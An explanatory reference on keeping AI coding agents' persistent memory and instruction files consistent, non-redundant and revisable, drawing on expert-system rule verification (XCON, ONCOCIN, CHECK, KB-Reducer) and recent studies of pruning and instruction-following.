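# Keeping the memory that AI agents write for themselves consistent, free of redundancy and open to revision

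## How agents keep written memory between sessions

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model carry out a task over many steps. The model picks an action, such as opening a file or running a command, reads the result, and picks the next action. Apart from what it learned in training, the model can use only its context window, which is the text it can read at one time. This text includes the user's request, the files the model has opened and the output of its commands. When a session ends, the model itself is unchanged, and the next session starts with an empty context window.

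UT Austin's 2026 lecture *Repository memory* gives an example of an agent repeating a mistake. On Monday a user reports that students on Windows cannot run one of the course's build commands. The agent proposes a line of code, and the user explains that this line is the bug, because it produces folder paths that Python on Windows cannot follow. The repair takes forty minutes and includes one wrong attempt. On Wednesday the user asks for the same command in a new assignment, and the agent, working on the same code, writes the faulty line again.

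Written memory is the usual remedy. During one session, a person or the agent writes a statement to a file or database, and in a later session the software around the model puts it back into the context window. A *memory entry* is one separately removable statement in an agent's stored notes, and a *memory store* is all the entries that an agent keeps between sessions. Entries do not change the model itself. They have an effect only when the model reads them, like any other text in the window. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, the program passes the project's instruction file to the model as a user message, and the model tries to follow it, but strict compliance is not guaranteed.

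Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found five that keep nothing from one session to the next. Four of those five are built to run benchmarks, where each task is independent of the others. Five other agents, including Cline, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI, are built for interactive work and do keep memory, since a developer who returns to the same project every day benefits from an agent that has kept the project's conventions.

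### Instruction files, automatic notes and searchable stores

People write instruction files for agents, such as CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code reads, and AGENTS.md, which Codex and many other agents read. Both are plain text with light formatting and usually sit in the project's folder beside the code. Kearns (2026), in *Writing an effective AGENTS.md*, a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, proposes testing every line by whether knowing it would change what the agent does. For example, the instructions for Kubo, a project in the Go programming language, tell agents to build with `make build` because the ordinary `go build` doesn't supply certain settings the program needs. That line passes the test because an experienced Go programmer could easily guess wrong. At the start of every session, Claude Code gives the model the full text of each CLAUDE.md file in the folder where the user starts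 it and in every folder above, up to a generous size limit.

Agents also write notes without anyone dictating them. Claude Code does this through auto memory, which is on by default in local sessions. The model saves four kinds of note: the user's role and working preferences, corrections and confirmed approaches, project decisions and deadlines that the code does not reveal, and pointers to outside information such as an issue tracker. It is supposed to skip whatever it could work out from the code and whatever CLAUDE.md already contains. Models also write to instruction files, so readers can't reliably tell who wrote a line from the file it is in. As Rombaut describes, Gemini CLI's model appends its notes to GEMINI.md, an instruction file that later sessions load, and Claude Code has a command that drafts a CLAUDE.md from the codebase.

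A memory store can also stay outside the context window until the agent looks something up. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes this setup for developers building their own agents. Claude sends a request to view, create, edit or delete a memory file, and the developer's program carries it out on files or database records. The tool's instructions tell Claude to view its memory directory before doing anything else and warn that its context window might be reset at any moment.

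OpenClaw, the open-source assistant deployed for two weeks in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), combines all of these. It inserts its instruction files into the context window on every turn. It also has a curated file of long-term memory, daily logs to which the agent only appends, and a tool that searches the memory files by meaning. The agent can modify any of these files, including its own operating instructions.

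Memory loaded into every session takes up room for as long as the file exists, which is why UT Austin calls it a tax on future sessions. Memory that an agent has to search for takes up no room until the agent looks for it, but a warning stored this way doesn't help an agent that never thinks to look.

### From a correction to the next session

Suppose a user of Claude Code sees the agent install a JavaScript package with npm and tells it to remember to always use pnpm instead. According to Anthropic, the model saves such a request to auto memory by writing a small topic file in a directory that belongs to the project. The file's header gives the kind of note, here a correction, and Claude Code adds the time of writing to the header.

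The directory also contains an index, MEMORY.md, with one line per entry. After each write to the index, Claude Code checks the file against two limits, 200 lines and 25 kilobytes. When the index is near a limit, Claude Code reminds the model to shorten it, move detail into topic files and merge or drop stale entries. If the index exceeds a limit, the write still succeeds, but the model gets an error message telling it to rewrite the index, because the next load will omit everything beyond the limit.

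When the user opens a new session the next day, Claude Code loads the index up to whichever limit comes first. The context window now contains a line about pnpm, but not the conversation in which the user explained it. The model can open the topic file if it needs more detail. Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a set period but not the memory files, so a note is normally still there after the transcript it came from is gone.

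GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, can instead store the same correction as a fact about the repository (the project's folder of code with its history), along with citations to the code that supports it. According to Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code*, an agent that verifies an existing memory can upvote it instead of storing a duplicate, and it can downvote an outdated memory and store a corrected one. Copilot recalls relevant memories when a session starts and deletes any that go unused for 28 days. If a user asks the agent to forget something, the agent only downvotes the memory, and the user has to go to the settings page to delete it permanently.

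OpenAI's *Memories* described in May 2026 how Codex waits until a conversation has been idle for a while, then extracts useful context in the background and injects it into later sessions. A correction is therefore not saved immediately, and a session that starts too soon may miss it. The feature was then off by default, and OpenAI advised teams to keep any rule that must always apply in AGENTS.md or in checked-in documentation.

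### What the makers say about conflicting and outdated lines

Claude Code and Codex both join nested instruction files into one text, ordered from the outermost folder to the innermost. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* states that files closer to the working folder override earlier ones because they appear later in the prompt. Anthropic, by contrast, says that if two instructions contradict each other, "Claude may pick one arbitrarily", and that the model may follow either when a user's personal rule clashes with a project rule. Kearns writes that under the official AGENTS.md convention, the closest file takes precedence and an explicit request from the user overrides any file, but adds that agents differ in how they find and combine files and that teams should test the agents they rely on.

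Anthropic's wording seems the safer description of both products. A model may favour the later of two conflicting lines, but OpenAI gives no figures on how reliably this happens. Codex has one override that does not depend on the model. If a folder contains AGENTS.override.md, the program leaves out that folder's AGENTS.md, so the model never sees it.

Agent makers mostly rely on later cleanup to deal with outdated lines. Anthropic asks users to review their instruction files periodically, and recent versions of Claude Code have a command that makes the model look for files that contradict each other, references to commands that do not exist, and instructions meant for older models. The command reports its findings with proposed edits and changes nothing until the user agrees. By default it checks instruction files, rules and several other kinds of configuration, but Anthropic's list does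 not mention the notes that Claude writes for itself. For those notes, the reminder about stale entries appears when the index is nearly full, regardless of how old or accurate the entries are.

An outdated note can do harm. Kearns observes that if a folder of machine-generated code moves, the old warning about its previous location is worse than no warning. UT Austin describes the same problem with workarounds. Someone removes a workaround from the code, but the instruction to use it stays in AGENTS.md, and every later session reads it. The lecture recommends deleting the note in the same change that makes it obsolete, which works if whoever changes the code knows the note exists.

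### Facts, preferences and instructions, at writing and at reading

A single memory file often mixes several kinds of entry, including facts ("The API tests need a local database"), preferences ("I like short commit messages") and instructions ("never edit the generated files"). An agent can often check whether a fact is true by reading the code. An instruction isn't true or false, so to find out whether it still applies, the agent has to ask whoever gave it or know why they gave it.

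A change to the memory can also happen either when someone writes to it or when the agent reads it. Anthropic illustrates writing with the memory tool's replace command, which changes the favourite colour in a preferences file from "blue" to "green" and leaves no record of the earlier value in the file. When the agent reads, the store can stay as it is while the software or the model selects which entries may influence the current answer.

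Before GitHub Copilot uses a stored fact about a repository, it checks the fact's citations against the current branch, the version of the code that the agent is working on. It uses only facts that pass. *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) explains that the company chose this method over curating the store offline, and that a check takes only a few simple read operations and caused no significant delay in its tests. Copilot may even record a fact from a proposed change that the team rejected, but the fact has no effect unless the current code supports it. Code cannot confirm preferences, so they are less well protected, and Copilot uses its "best judgment" about them.

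*What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026) describes a system that links an old value to the one that replaced it. The system suppresses the old value when a question is about the present and makes it available again when a question is about the past. In one matched set of comparisons, the version without any forgetting scored lowest, and the version that forgot without regard to the question scored second lowest. So an agent that keeps every observation still needs a way to leave some out of an answer, and this works better when the rule for doing so takes the question into account.

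### An example file

The rest of this reference uses one invented memory file for a software project as its example. A *commit* is a set of changes saved to the project's history, and the *test suite* is the project's collection of automated checks.

- **E1** "Run the full test suite before every commit."
- **E2** "Always run all tests prior to committing."
- **E3** "The full suite takes 40 minutes."
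- **E4** "Finish each commit within 10 minutes."
- **E5** "Report progress with print()."
- **E6** "Skip the tests when only documentation changed."
- **E7** "Commit at most once a day."

The file contains only the words in quotation marks. Someone wrote E5 while the logger, which normally records a program's messages, was broken, and someone wrote E7 because of E3.

E2 repeats E1 in other words. E1, E3 and E4 cannot all be right, because a 40-minute test run does not fit into a 10-minute commit. E5 is out of date, since the logger works again. E6 makes an exception to E1 and E2 that neither of them includes. E7 depends on E3, but the file doesn't record this.

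### Where research has gone

Researchers have worked more on adding to agents' memory stores than on clearing them out. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting state, labels each work with one or more operations it addresses. Of these works, 269 address retrieval and 200 address writing, while 88 address auditing, 66 forgetting, and 27 rollback (returning to an earlier state).

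The survey presents these counts as a scoped map of the literature, not a census. However, its searches specifically targeted work on deletion, authority and rollback, so the choice of searches is unlikely to explain the shortage. The shortage is also shrinking, as the share of each year's works that touch on forgetting, auditing or rollback rose from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026. The share for rollback alone stayed below 10%, and none of the 435 works reports how often agents recover from corrupted stored state or what resources recovery takes.

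## How expert systems checked and maintained their rules

People struggled to keep large collections of written rules consistent long before language models existed. An *expert system* is a program that gives advice in a narrow field, such as drug dosing, by applying rules obtained from specialists. Each rule has the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this". The rules make up the system's *knowledge base*, and a separate program, the *inference engine*, selects which rules to try and in what order. A rule *fires* when its conditions hold. Its conclusion may satisfy a condition of another rule, so one input can set off a chain of rules.

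A knowledge base, like an agent's memory store, grows one statement at a time, and an old statement keeps its effect until it is removed. By the 1980s some knowledge bases had grown too large for anyone to check by reading, and researchers began to write programs that looked for faults in the rules.

### XCON and the cost of changing rules

One of the best-known expert systems was R1, which Digital Equipment Corporation later renamed XCON. McDermott's *The Formative Years* describes how R1 took a customer's order for a VAX computer, worked out which parts to add or substitute to complete it, and drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components fitted together. Digital's manufacturing staff used it regularly from January 1980.

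R1 had 772 rules in 1980. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) counted 6,200, of which about half changed every year, or roughly 60 a week. The University of Auckland's *Configuring the Computer System*, a course text that draws on an article by Digital's staff, gives a count of 10,129 for September 1988 and reports Digital's claim that XCON saved it about $40 million a year. These counts may not all measure the same thing, since *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) still mentions estimates of up to 6,000 rules. It also cites Digital's estimate that 40 to 50% of the product knowledge changed each year, which is consistent with the rate of change reported in 1987.

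XCON continued to configure computers satisfactorily, according to Soloway and colleagues, but became harder and harder to change. One rule that the University of Auckland translates into English shows why. It decides whether a certain type of disk drive goes into a certain cabinet, and has 14 conditions and five actions. Some conditions describe the hardware, while others only control the order of work. For example, the rule applies only after every drive on a different connection, the "idc bus", has its place and the other cabinets have no free disk spaces. It relies on other rules to do that work but doesn't name them.

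Suppose an engineer adds a new drive for the idc bus to the product catalogue and forgets to write a rule that places it. Any order that includes the new drive now has an unplaced drive on that bus, so the old rule, though unchanged, never fires, and the second drive doesn't get a cabinet either. To foresee this, the engineer would need to know why the old rule has the condition that stopped it, and the reason isn't written down in the condition. Yen, Juang and MacGregor, in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, regard this as a general problem of large rule-based systems, where the purpose of a rule is usually not well specified and the rule is therefore hard to understand and modify.

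Digital responded by developing a new rule language, RIME, and rewriting XCON in it. Wright and colleagues recount that the product knowledge had become too complex for one person to maintain, so the project divided the rules into modules, and each maintainer could specialise in part of the product range. It is less clear whether this made maintenance cheaper. Soloway and colleagues assessed RIME's potential while the new version was still being written, too early to show how it held up after years of changes.

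### Tabulating every case

A team at Stanford tried to catch faults in the rules of ONCOCIN, a system that advised doctors on patients receiving experimental cancer treatments, while the rules were still being written. Builders of earlier systems had mostly found bad rules by running test cases and tracing wrong answers to their source. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe (1982), in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*, point out that even hundreds of test runs rarely guarantee a correct knowledge base, and that a new system often can't run any tests until most of its rules exist. The team therefore wrote a program that examined the rules without running the system.

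The program groups all rules that set the same quantity in the same context, such as the dose of one drug within one drug combination. For each group, it lists every condition its rules use, builds a table with one row for each combination of the conditions' values, and enters the rules that would succeed in each row. Two rules in the same row conflict if they give different results and are redundant if they give the same result. An empty row suggests that a rule is missing.

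One of their examples concerns the dose of the drug cytoxan. Seven rules set this dose, using three conditions with two possible values each, so the table has eight rows.

| Blood counts call for a lower dose | First cycle of chemotherapy | First cycle after significant radiation | Rules that apply | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | 80, default rule 76 | No fault |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 667, 67 | Redundancy |
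| No | Yes | No | Default rule 76 | No fault |
| Yes | Yes | No | None | Missing rule |
| No | No | Yes | 82, default rule 76 | No fault |
| Yes | No | Yes | 600, 69 | Conflict |
| No | No | No | Default rule 76 | No fault |
| Yes | No | No | None | Missing rule |

The conflict could have harmed a patient. Rules 600 and 69 both start from the previous dose or 250 milligrams per square metre of body surface, whichever is lower. Rule 69 then reduces this amount because of the patient's blood counts, but rule 600 doesn't. In the first row, rules 80 and 76 also give different doses, but the program reports no conflict. Rule 76 is a default, which ONCOCIN tries only after all the normal rules have failed, so the two never both set the dose. The program can tell these cases apart only because it takes into account the order in which the inference engine tries the rules.

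Suwa and colleagues ran the checker periodically as they built ONCOCIN, and it suggested rules that their cancer specialist had overlooked. Most of the conflicts and redundancies it found arose because someone had given a rule the wrong context, which put it in the wrong table. The specialists found the tables much easier to interpret than a list of rules.

The team did not treat every redundancy as an error. ONCOCIN stops at the first rule that succeeds, so a second copy of a rule is harmless until someone edits one copy but not the other. The same could happen to E1 and E2 in the example file. But in systems that add up evidence for a conclusion, a duplicate does harm immediately because the system counts the same evidence twice.

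Tables of this kind grow very quickly, since *p* conditions that can each take *m* values produce *m*^*p* rows. *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems* (Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh, 1992) gives the example of a knowledge base with 144 rules and 49 conditions of three values each, which would need about 2.4 × 10²³ rows in a single table. Their program, COVER, needed only about 11,000 combinations, because it combined only conditions that existing rules connect and stopped extending a combination once it found that no rule covered it. ONCOCIN avoided the problem because its contexts split the rules into small groups. Such grouping doesn't always help. In two of the knowledge bases that Preece's group maintained, over 90% of the rules set the same quantity and would have ended up in one table.

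### Comparing rules in pairs

A team at Lockheed built CHECK, a rule checker for the company's expert system software. It compares every rule with every other rule and stores the results in three tables. As Preece and colleagues explain, the first table records whether two rules' conditions are the same, different or in conflict, or whether one rule's conditions include all of the other's. The second does the same for their conclusions. The third records where one rule's conclusion appears among another rule's conditions, and CHECK searches this table for loops.

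Comparing every pair of rules takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons for *n* rules. That would be 19,900 for a memory index of 200 lines, the most that Claude Code loads, and about 19 million for XCON's 6,200 rules.

The first account of the program, *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* (1985), covers redundant, conflicting, subsumed, missing and circular rules, and two kinds of dead end. *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* (Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues, 1987) adds unnecessary conditions to the list of faults. The table below defines these faults in general terms, mostly following Preece and colleagues, whose definitions cover more than CHECK could detect. An *allowed input* is any set of facts that a user could enter without contradiction.

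| Fault | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant rule | Removing the rule changes no final conclusion for any allowed input | A second copy of a rule |
| Subsumed rule | Another rule reaches the same conclusion, and whenever this rule's conditions hold, the other rule's conditions hold too | "If A and B, then C" beside "If A, then C" |
| Conflict | Some allowed input leads to conclusions that cannot hold together | "If A, then C" beside "If A, then not C" |
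| Unnecessary condition | Deleting the condition changes nothing that the rules as a whole conclude | B in "If A and B, then C" beside "If A and not B, then C" |
| Circular rules | Each rule's conclusion is a condition of the next rule, and the last rule's conclusion is a condition of the first | "If A, then B" and "If B, then A" |
| Dead-end condition | No user can supply the condition and no rule concludes it | A value that nothing in the system ever produces |
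| Unreachable conclusion | The conclusion is not a final answer and no other rule uses it | "Profesor", misspelt, where other rules use "professor" |
| Missing rule | Some allowed input leads to no final conclusion | Rules for small and large orders but none for medium ones |

A rule is redundant if another rule subsumes it, or if several other rules together lead to the same conclusion. In the example file, E1 would subsume an entry that told the agent to run the full test suite before commits that change the database. E6 also covers a narrower situation than E1, but it gives the opposite instruction, so it is an exception. Ripple-down rules, a later method, attach such exceptions to the rule they correct.

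Some of these patterns are deliberate. Designers write subsumed rules for inference engines that try a specific rule first and fall back on a general one. Preece and colleagues would still warn the designer, because the arrangement fails if someone later moves the rules to an engine that tries them in a different order. A circular pair of rules can also be useful if the user can supply either fact, since the engine can then infer the other.

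Even where the fault is real, the report may point to the wrong rule. Preece and colleagues apply CHECK's method to a small set of rules about university members, which includes these three:

- Students without a bachelor's degree are undergraduates.
- Students are undergraduates.
- Students with a bachelor's degree are graduate students.

CHECK reports that the second rule subsumes the first. Deleting the first rule as redundant would leave the second in conflict with the third. Deleting the second rule is better because it removes both the redundancy and the conflict. The second rule was probably missing a condition, which would explain the redundancy.

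Nguyen and colleagues write that they used CHECK on a wide variety of knowledge bases. Preece and colleagues object that the papers on CHECK give no examples from real knowledge bases, so it is hard to say how many serious faults CHECK caught. They also point out that CHECK looks for redundancy and conflict only between two rules at a time.

### Following chains of rules

Suppose that a system has these four rules, adapted from Preece and colleagues, and that a user can enter only whether someone is a professor:

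1. If someone is a professor, they have a PhD.
2. If someone has a PhD, they have a bachelor's degree.
3. If someone has a bachelor's degree, they are a graduate.
4. If someone is a professor, they are a graduate.

The first three rules already lead from "professor" to "graduate", so the fourth is redundant. CHECK doesn't detect this because rule 4 has the same conclusion as rule 3 but a different condition, and the same condition as rule 1 but a different conclusion.

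KB-Reducer, which Ginsberg (1988), in *Knowledge-Base Reduction*, developed, can find it. For each conclusion the program works out a *label*, which lists the smallest sets of user inputs that lead to that conclusion. The idea comes from truth maintenance systems, which record what each conclusion depends on. KB-Reducer begins with rules that depend only on user input and then moves on to rules that depend on the conclusions of earlier ones:

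- Rules 1 and 4 depend only on user input. Rule 1 puts {professor} in the label for "has a PhD", and rule 4 puts {professor} in the label for "graduate".
- Rule 2 needs a PhD. Its label is {professor}, so {professor} also leads to "has a bachelor's degree".
- Rule 3 needs a bachelor's degree, so it puts {professor} in the label for "graduate" a second time.

KB-Reducer keeps any rule that is the only source of some entry in a label. Rules 1 and 2 pass this test. Rules 3 and 4 both supply the same entry for "graduate", so the program reports them together, and the designer can delete either one but not both. If users could also enter a bachelor's degree directly, rule 3 would be the only one that dealt with graduates who are not professors, and the designer could delete only rule 4. Whether a rule is redundant therefore depends on the possible inputs as well as on the rules.

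The same labels expose contradictions. If rule 4 were changed to "If someone is a professor, they are not a graduate", its condition would still differ from rule 3's, so CHECK would report no conflict. But KB-Reducer would find {professor} in the labels for both "graduate" and "not a graduate", which means that every professor who used the system would get both answers.

Two conclusions can also clash when their labels differ. In another example from Preece and colleagues, a designer has declared that nobody can be both a student and a member of staff. Under the rules, university members who are enrolled are students, and those who teach are staff. KB-Reducer combines the two labels into one input, a university member who is enrolled and also teaches. The designer hasn't ruled out this input, so the program reports a potential contradiction. The designer must then decide whether to change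 a rule or declare that such people don't exist.

Ginsberg states that the method can in principle find every potential contradiction and redundancy, provided the rules are no more expressive than propositional logic, which combines true-or-false statements with "and", "or" and "not". Any method with this guarantee will take an impractical amount of time on some knowledge bases. In the worst case, KB-Reducer has to consider 3^*n* sets for *n* inputs, because each input can be present, negated or left out. Real rules rarely distinguish so many cases. The program generated 35,000 sets in ten hours of computing on a knowledge base of 570 rules. After a later change, it should only need to redo the affected parts.

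The program cannot build labels when rules form a loop. It reports the loop, but the designer must break it before the program can search for redundancy and contradiction. According to Preece and colleagues, the first version's results on redundancy also depended on the order in which it processed the rules, a flaw that Ginsberg and a co-author later corrected.

### Why the checkers do not work on prose

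These programs could compare rules without understanding medicine or universities because every rule used the same name for the same thing. The seven rules for the cytoxan dose, for example, all use the name NORMALCOUNTS for the blood count condition and give it the value YES or NO. E1 and E2 do not share names in this way, so a program that compares names cannot match "the full test suite" with "all tests". EVA, a later checker from Lockheed, accepted synonyms, but only those someone had declared by hand. The checkers also depended on experts to say which facts exclude each other, as when Preece and colleagues declare that a patient cannot be both male and pregnant. In the example file, a checker could find the conflict between E1, E3 and E4 only if someone had stated that the test run counts towards the ten minutes allowed for a commit.

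Expert system rules also state the conditions under which they apply. A checker can examine only the conditions that are written down, and E5 doesn't mention the broken logger that prompted it. XCON's maintainers had a similar difficulty with the reasons behind rules, although the rules did include their conditions.

The third difference is in how the rules take effect. The ONCOCIN checker could dismiss the clash between rules 80 and 76 because the engine always tries defaults last. An agent has no such fixed procedure for choosing between E1 and E6 after a change to the documentation. The choice is left to the language model, which Anthropic warns may choose arbitrarily. A checker could report that the two entries disagree, but it could not predict what the agent would do.

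Knowledge written in a restricted language can be checked automatically, but some things can't be expressed in it. AT&T accepted this limit when it built its own system for configuring telephone equipment, some of which changed almost as fast as Digital's products. Wright and colleagues used a language that could not express negation and had no full version of "or", partly so that its checks would run in reasonable time. The checks often caught inconsistencies before anyone ran the system, and they report no major problems in describing their products with the language.

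*NeuSymMS* (Sultan, Thuraisamy and Rajaratnam, 2026) applies a similar restriction to agent memory. A language model first translates a conversation into short facts with a subject, a relation and a value, such as "user, lives_in, Toronto". CLIPS, an expert system tool developed at NASA, then compares each new fact with the stored ones. If a relation can have only one value at a time, as with a home city, CLIPS replaces the old fact with the new one. If it can have several, as with the languages a person speaks, CLIPS keeps them all.

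CLIPS applies its rules the same way every time, but the outcome still depends on the model's translation. If the model calls a relation "lives_in" in one fact and "home_city" in another, a rule that looks for matching relations will miss a contradiction between the two facts. The format also has no separate place for a condition, so to store E6 the model would have to put "when only documentation changed" in the text of the value, which the engine compares by spelling.

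## When an entry is redundant

A memory entry is *redundant* if removing it, while keeping the other entries, would not change what the agent does. In an expert system, the test for a redundant rule is instead whether removing it would change the system's conclusions.

### Four kinds of redundancy

The simplest kind of redundancy is identical text, such as the same line in both a project's CLAUDE.md and its AGENTS.md. The second kind is paraphrase, as with E1 and E2 in the example file.

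In the third kind of redundancy, a more general entry implies a narrower one, as E1 implies a line that requires the full suite before database changes. Deleting the narrower line is safe while E1 stays unchanged. If someone later relaxes E1 to "before every release", the agent will no longer run the full suite before database changes, even though nobody decided to drop that requirement.

The fourth kind is an entry that the model would obey without being told, because of its training or because the code makes the right choice obvious. Rules that another program already enforces are similar. Many projects run a *linter*, a program that checks code for style and simple errors, and their instruction files often repeat the linter's rules. In *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026) had a language model look for such rules in the instruction files of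 100 popular projects. The model flagged 62 files, and one of the researchers confirmed 58 of them.

The first three kinds of redundancy depend mainly on the text, but the fourth depends on which agent reads it. A line can be redundant for one agent and necessary for another that loads the same file.

Repeating an instruction is useful when it makes the agent more likely to comply and redundant when it doesn't. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), earlier Claude models sometimes needed an instruction more than once, so Claude Code's standing instructions explained some tools in two places. The company found that it could delete the repeats for newer models.

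### Comparing the text of entries

String matching compares entries character by character. It is fast and reliably finds identical lines, but it would not match E1 with E2, which share only one whole word, "run". Looser matching, which tolerates small differences in spelling and wording, can recognise a lightly edited line but would probably still miss E2.

Embedding similarity is a better measure of whether two entries mean the same thing. An embedding model converts each entry into a list of numbers, and texts on similar subjects get similar lists. E1 and E2 would score as close. But "use X" and "never use X" would often score as close too, because they are about the same subject, so a program that merges everything above some threshold could keep the permission and delete the prohibition. The score is also the same in both directions, so it can't show which of two related entries is more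 general, or that E6 is an exception to E1.

A *judge*, a language model that compares entries, can determine whether implication runs one way or both ways if it is asked two questions: would an agent that obeys the first entry always obey the second, and would an agent that obeys the second always obey the first? Two yeses indicate a paraphrase, while one yes indicates that one entry implies the other. The answers may depend on facts outside the file, though. If the project has tests that don't belong to the suite, "all tests" includes more than "the full test suite", and E1 no longer covers E2.

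Judges also make mistakes, and comparing entries seems harder than recognising a familiar type of line. The model that dos Santos and colleagues used was right about 93% of the files it flagged for linter rules, but only 57% of those it flagged for conflicting instructions. They checked only flagged files, so it's unknown how many cases the model missed. The prompt contained only the instruction file, so the model couldn't check whether a project's linter enforced a given rule.

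Even a perfect judge would miss some redundancy if it compared only two entries at a time. Suppose the full suite consists of unit tests and integration tests, and the file has a separate entry requiring each. Together these entries make E1 redundant, though neither does so alone. The rule checker CHECK had the same limitation.

### The minimum cover

None of these comparisons can tell whether a model would have obeyed an entry anyway. For that, someone has to remove the entry and watch what the agent does. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, gives a formal target for such tests. Let *D* be a set of instructions and *j* a task with requirements that the agent can't see directly. Let *q*(*c*, *D*, *j*) be the probability that the agent's work on *j* meets requirement *c* when the agent has instructions *D*. Then:

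- *S*(*D*) is the average of *q*(*c*, *D*, *j*) over all tasks and their requirements.
- *M* is the collection of instruction sets for which *S*(*D*) is as high as any set can make it.
- The *minimum cover*, *D*\*, is the set in *M* with the fewest instructions.

The excess size of a file is |*D*| / |*D*\*| − 1, where |*D*| is the number of instructions in the file and |*D*\*| is the number in its minimum cover. A file of seven instructions whose minimum cover has four is 75% too large.

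Under this definition, size is only a tie-breaker, so an instruction that raises average compliance by a tenth of a percentage point belongs in the minimum cover. The definition also includes all possible instructions, even ones nobody has written. One well-worded new sentence might replace three existing entries, but deleting entries can't produce that sentence.

### Why single removals mislead

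An obvious way to trim a file is to remove each entry in turn, run some tasks, put the entry back, and finally delete every entry whose absence made no difference. Suppose that the agent in the example project runs the full suite before a commit with these probabilities (the numbers are invented):

| Entries in the file | Chance that the agent runs the full suite |
|---|---|
| E1 and E2 | 95% |
| E1 only | 95% |
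| E2 only | 95% |
| Neither | 30% |

Removing either E1 or E2 has no effect while the other remains, so each seems safe to delete, but deleting both loses the rule. Subrahmanyam and Choudhary (2026) prove the general case in *Beyond Marginal Influence*. If any one of *k* records (*k* ≥ 2) is enough to produce a decision, removing a single record has no effect, but removing all of them does.

The fix is to test each removal against the entries that remain, not against the original file. Once E2 is gone, removing E1 lowers the chance to 30%, so E1 stays. This takes only *n* tests for *n* entries, and if the tests are accurate, every entry left in the file was necessary when it was tested. The file may not be the smallest possible, however. Suppose it also has separate entries for unit and integration tests. If the tester removes E1 first, both of those become necessary, and the file ends up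 with two entries where one would do.

Some pairs of entries can only be removed together. An example is "Multiply prices by 100 before saving them" and "Divide prices by 100 after loading them". Removing only one makes every price wrong by a factor of 100, but a new project could remove both and show the same prices.

Because entries can combine in any of these ways, a full audit may have to test every subset of the file. A file with *n* entries has 2^*n* subsets, so the example file has 128. Chakrabarti found that the median instruction file in 1,867 public projects held 39 instructions at its last recorded version, and a file of that size has about 550 billion subsets.

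Each of those tests also needs many runs, since an agent may ignore an instruction on one run and follow it on the next. Suppose E1 and E2 together achieved 98%, making E2 a case of useful emphasis. A tester would need roughly 600 runs with each version of the file to have an 80% chance of telling 98% from 95% at the usual significance level. If none of the test tasks ends in a commit, both entries will look useless no matter how many runs the tester does.

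### What cheaper searches give up

Subrahmanyam and Choudhary tried to reduce the number of tests by removing entries in blocks. Their method, JointCore, first removes all the entries and tests whether the decision stays the same. If the decision changes, JointCore splits the block in half and tests each half, continuing down to single entries where necessary. It discards any block whose removal leaves the decision unchanged. The search needs at most 2*n* − 1 tests for *n* entries, or 77 for a file of 39, and far fewer if most of the entries are irrelevant.

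They compared several methods on 6,912 artificial cases in which they knew exactly which records each decision required, and in which every record had an assigned cost:

| Method | Kept enough evidence | Found a cheapest sufficient set | Average number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the four records most similar to the question | 94.4% | 22.2% | 0 |
| Remove each record from the full set, then delete all that seemed free | 66.7% | 66.7% | 30 |
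| Remove records one after another, testing against what is left | 100% | 100% | 30 |
| JointCore | 100% | 100% | 11.1 |

In a third of the cases, the naive procedure (second row) discarded evidence that the decision needed. The perfect scores below it are partly due to how the cases were built, since neither method guarantees a cheapest set in general. When language models made the decisions instead of an exact program, JointCore found a cheapest set in 50.6% of cases and one-after-another removal did so in 43.1%. Both always preserved the model's original decision, but a model can reach the same decision without the evidence that justifies it.

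These searches also protect only one decision at a time. An instruction file has to serve every task in the project, and a record that doesn't affect the current decision may contain a prohibition that matters in a later one. Subrahmanyam and Choudhary warn that deleting records of authorisation or consent can enable harmful actions, and they would keep a full archive as a backup for any trimmed memory.

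Removing only duplicates takes even less work, but it leaves a lot of excess text. Chakrabarti scored different ways of maintaining instructions against a known reference set. One method, modelled on ACE, a system that continually prunes duplicates, produced files 30% larger than the reference set on coding conventions and 96% larger on real user requests.

### How many instructions a model can follow

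Removing redundant entries is worthwhile only if extra text does some harm. In 2025, *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* tested 20 models by asking for a business report that contained up to 500 specified words. The best model included 68% of them. That figure is out of date, because when Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* repeated the test in 2026, current models included all 500 words. GPT-5.5 included about 99% of 5,000 words, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the weakest of the new models tested, began to miss words at around 750.

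But including a word is an easy instruction, and those scores count each word separately. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models between one and 12 constraints, such as avoiding a certain letter or writing an exact number of paragraphs, and counted how often a response met all of them. With eight constraints, the models met each one about 41% of the time but all eight only 5.7% of the time. Even the best model, GPT-5.5, fell below 50% complete success at seven constraints.

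The two results for GPT-5.5 are compatible. A model that includes 99% of 5,000 words still misses about 50, so it would fail a test that required every word. Vasileva also found that failures were nearly independent, so the chance of meeting every requirement is roughly the product of the chances of meeting each one. A model that follows each rule 95% of the time would follow ten rules at once only about 60% of the time.

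*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) found the same pattern with longer lists. Five models wrote short essays given 10 to 160 rules, most of them about words to include or avoid. Claude Sonnet 5 produced a perfect response 94% of the time with 10 rules, 24% with 40 and never with 80. With 80 rules, the other four models each did so at most 2% of the time.

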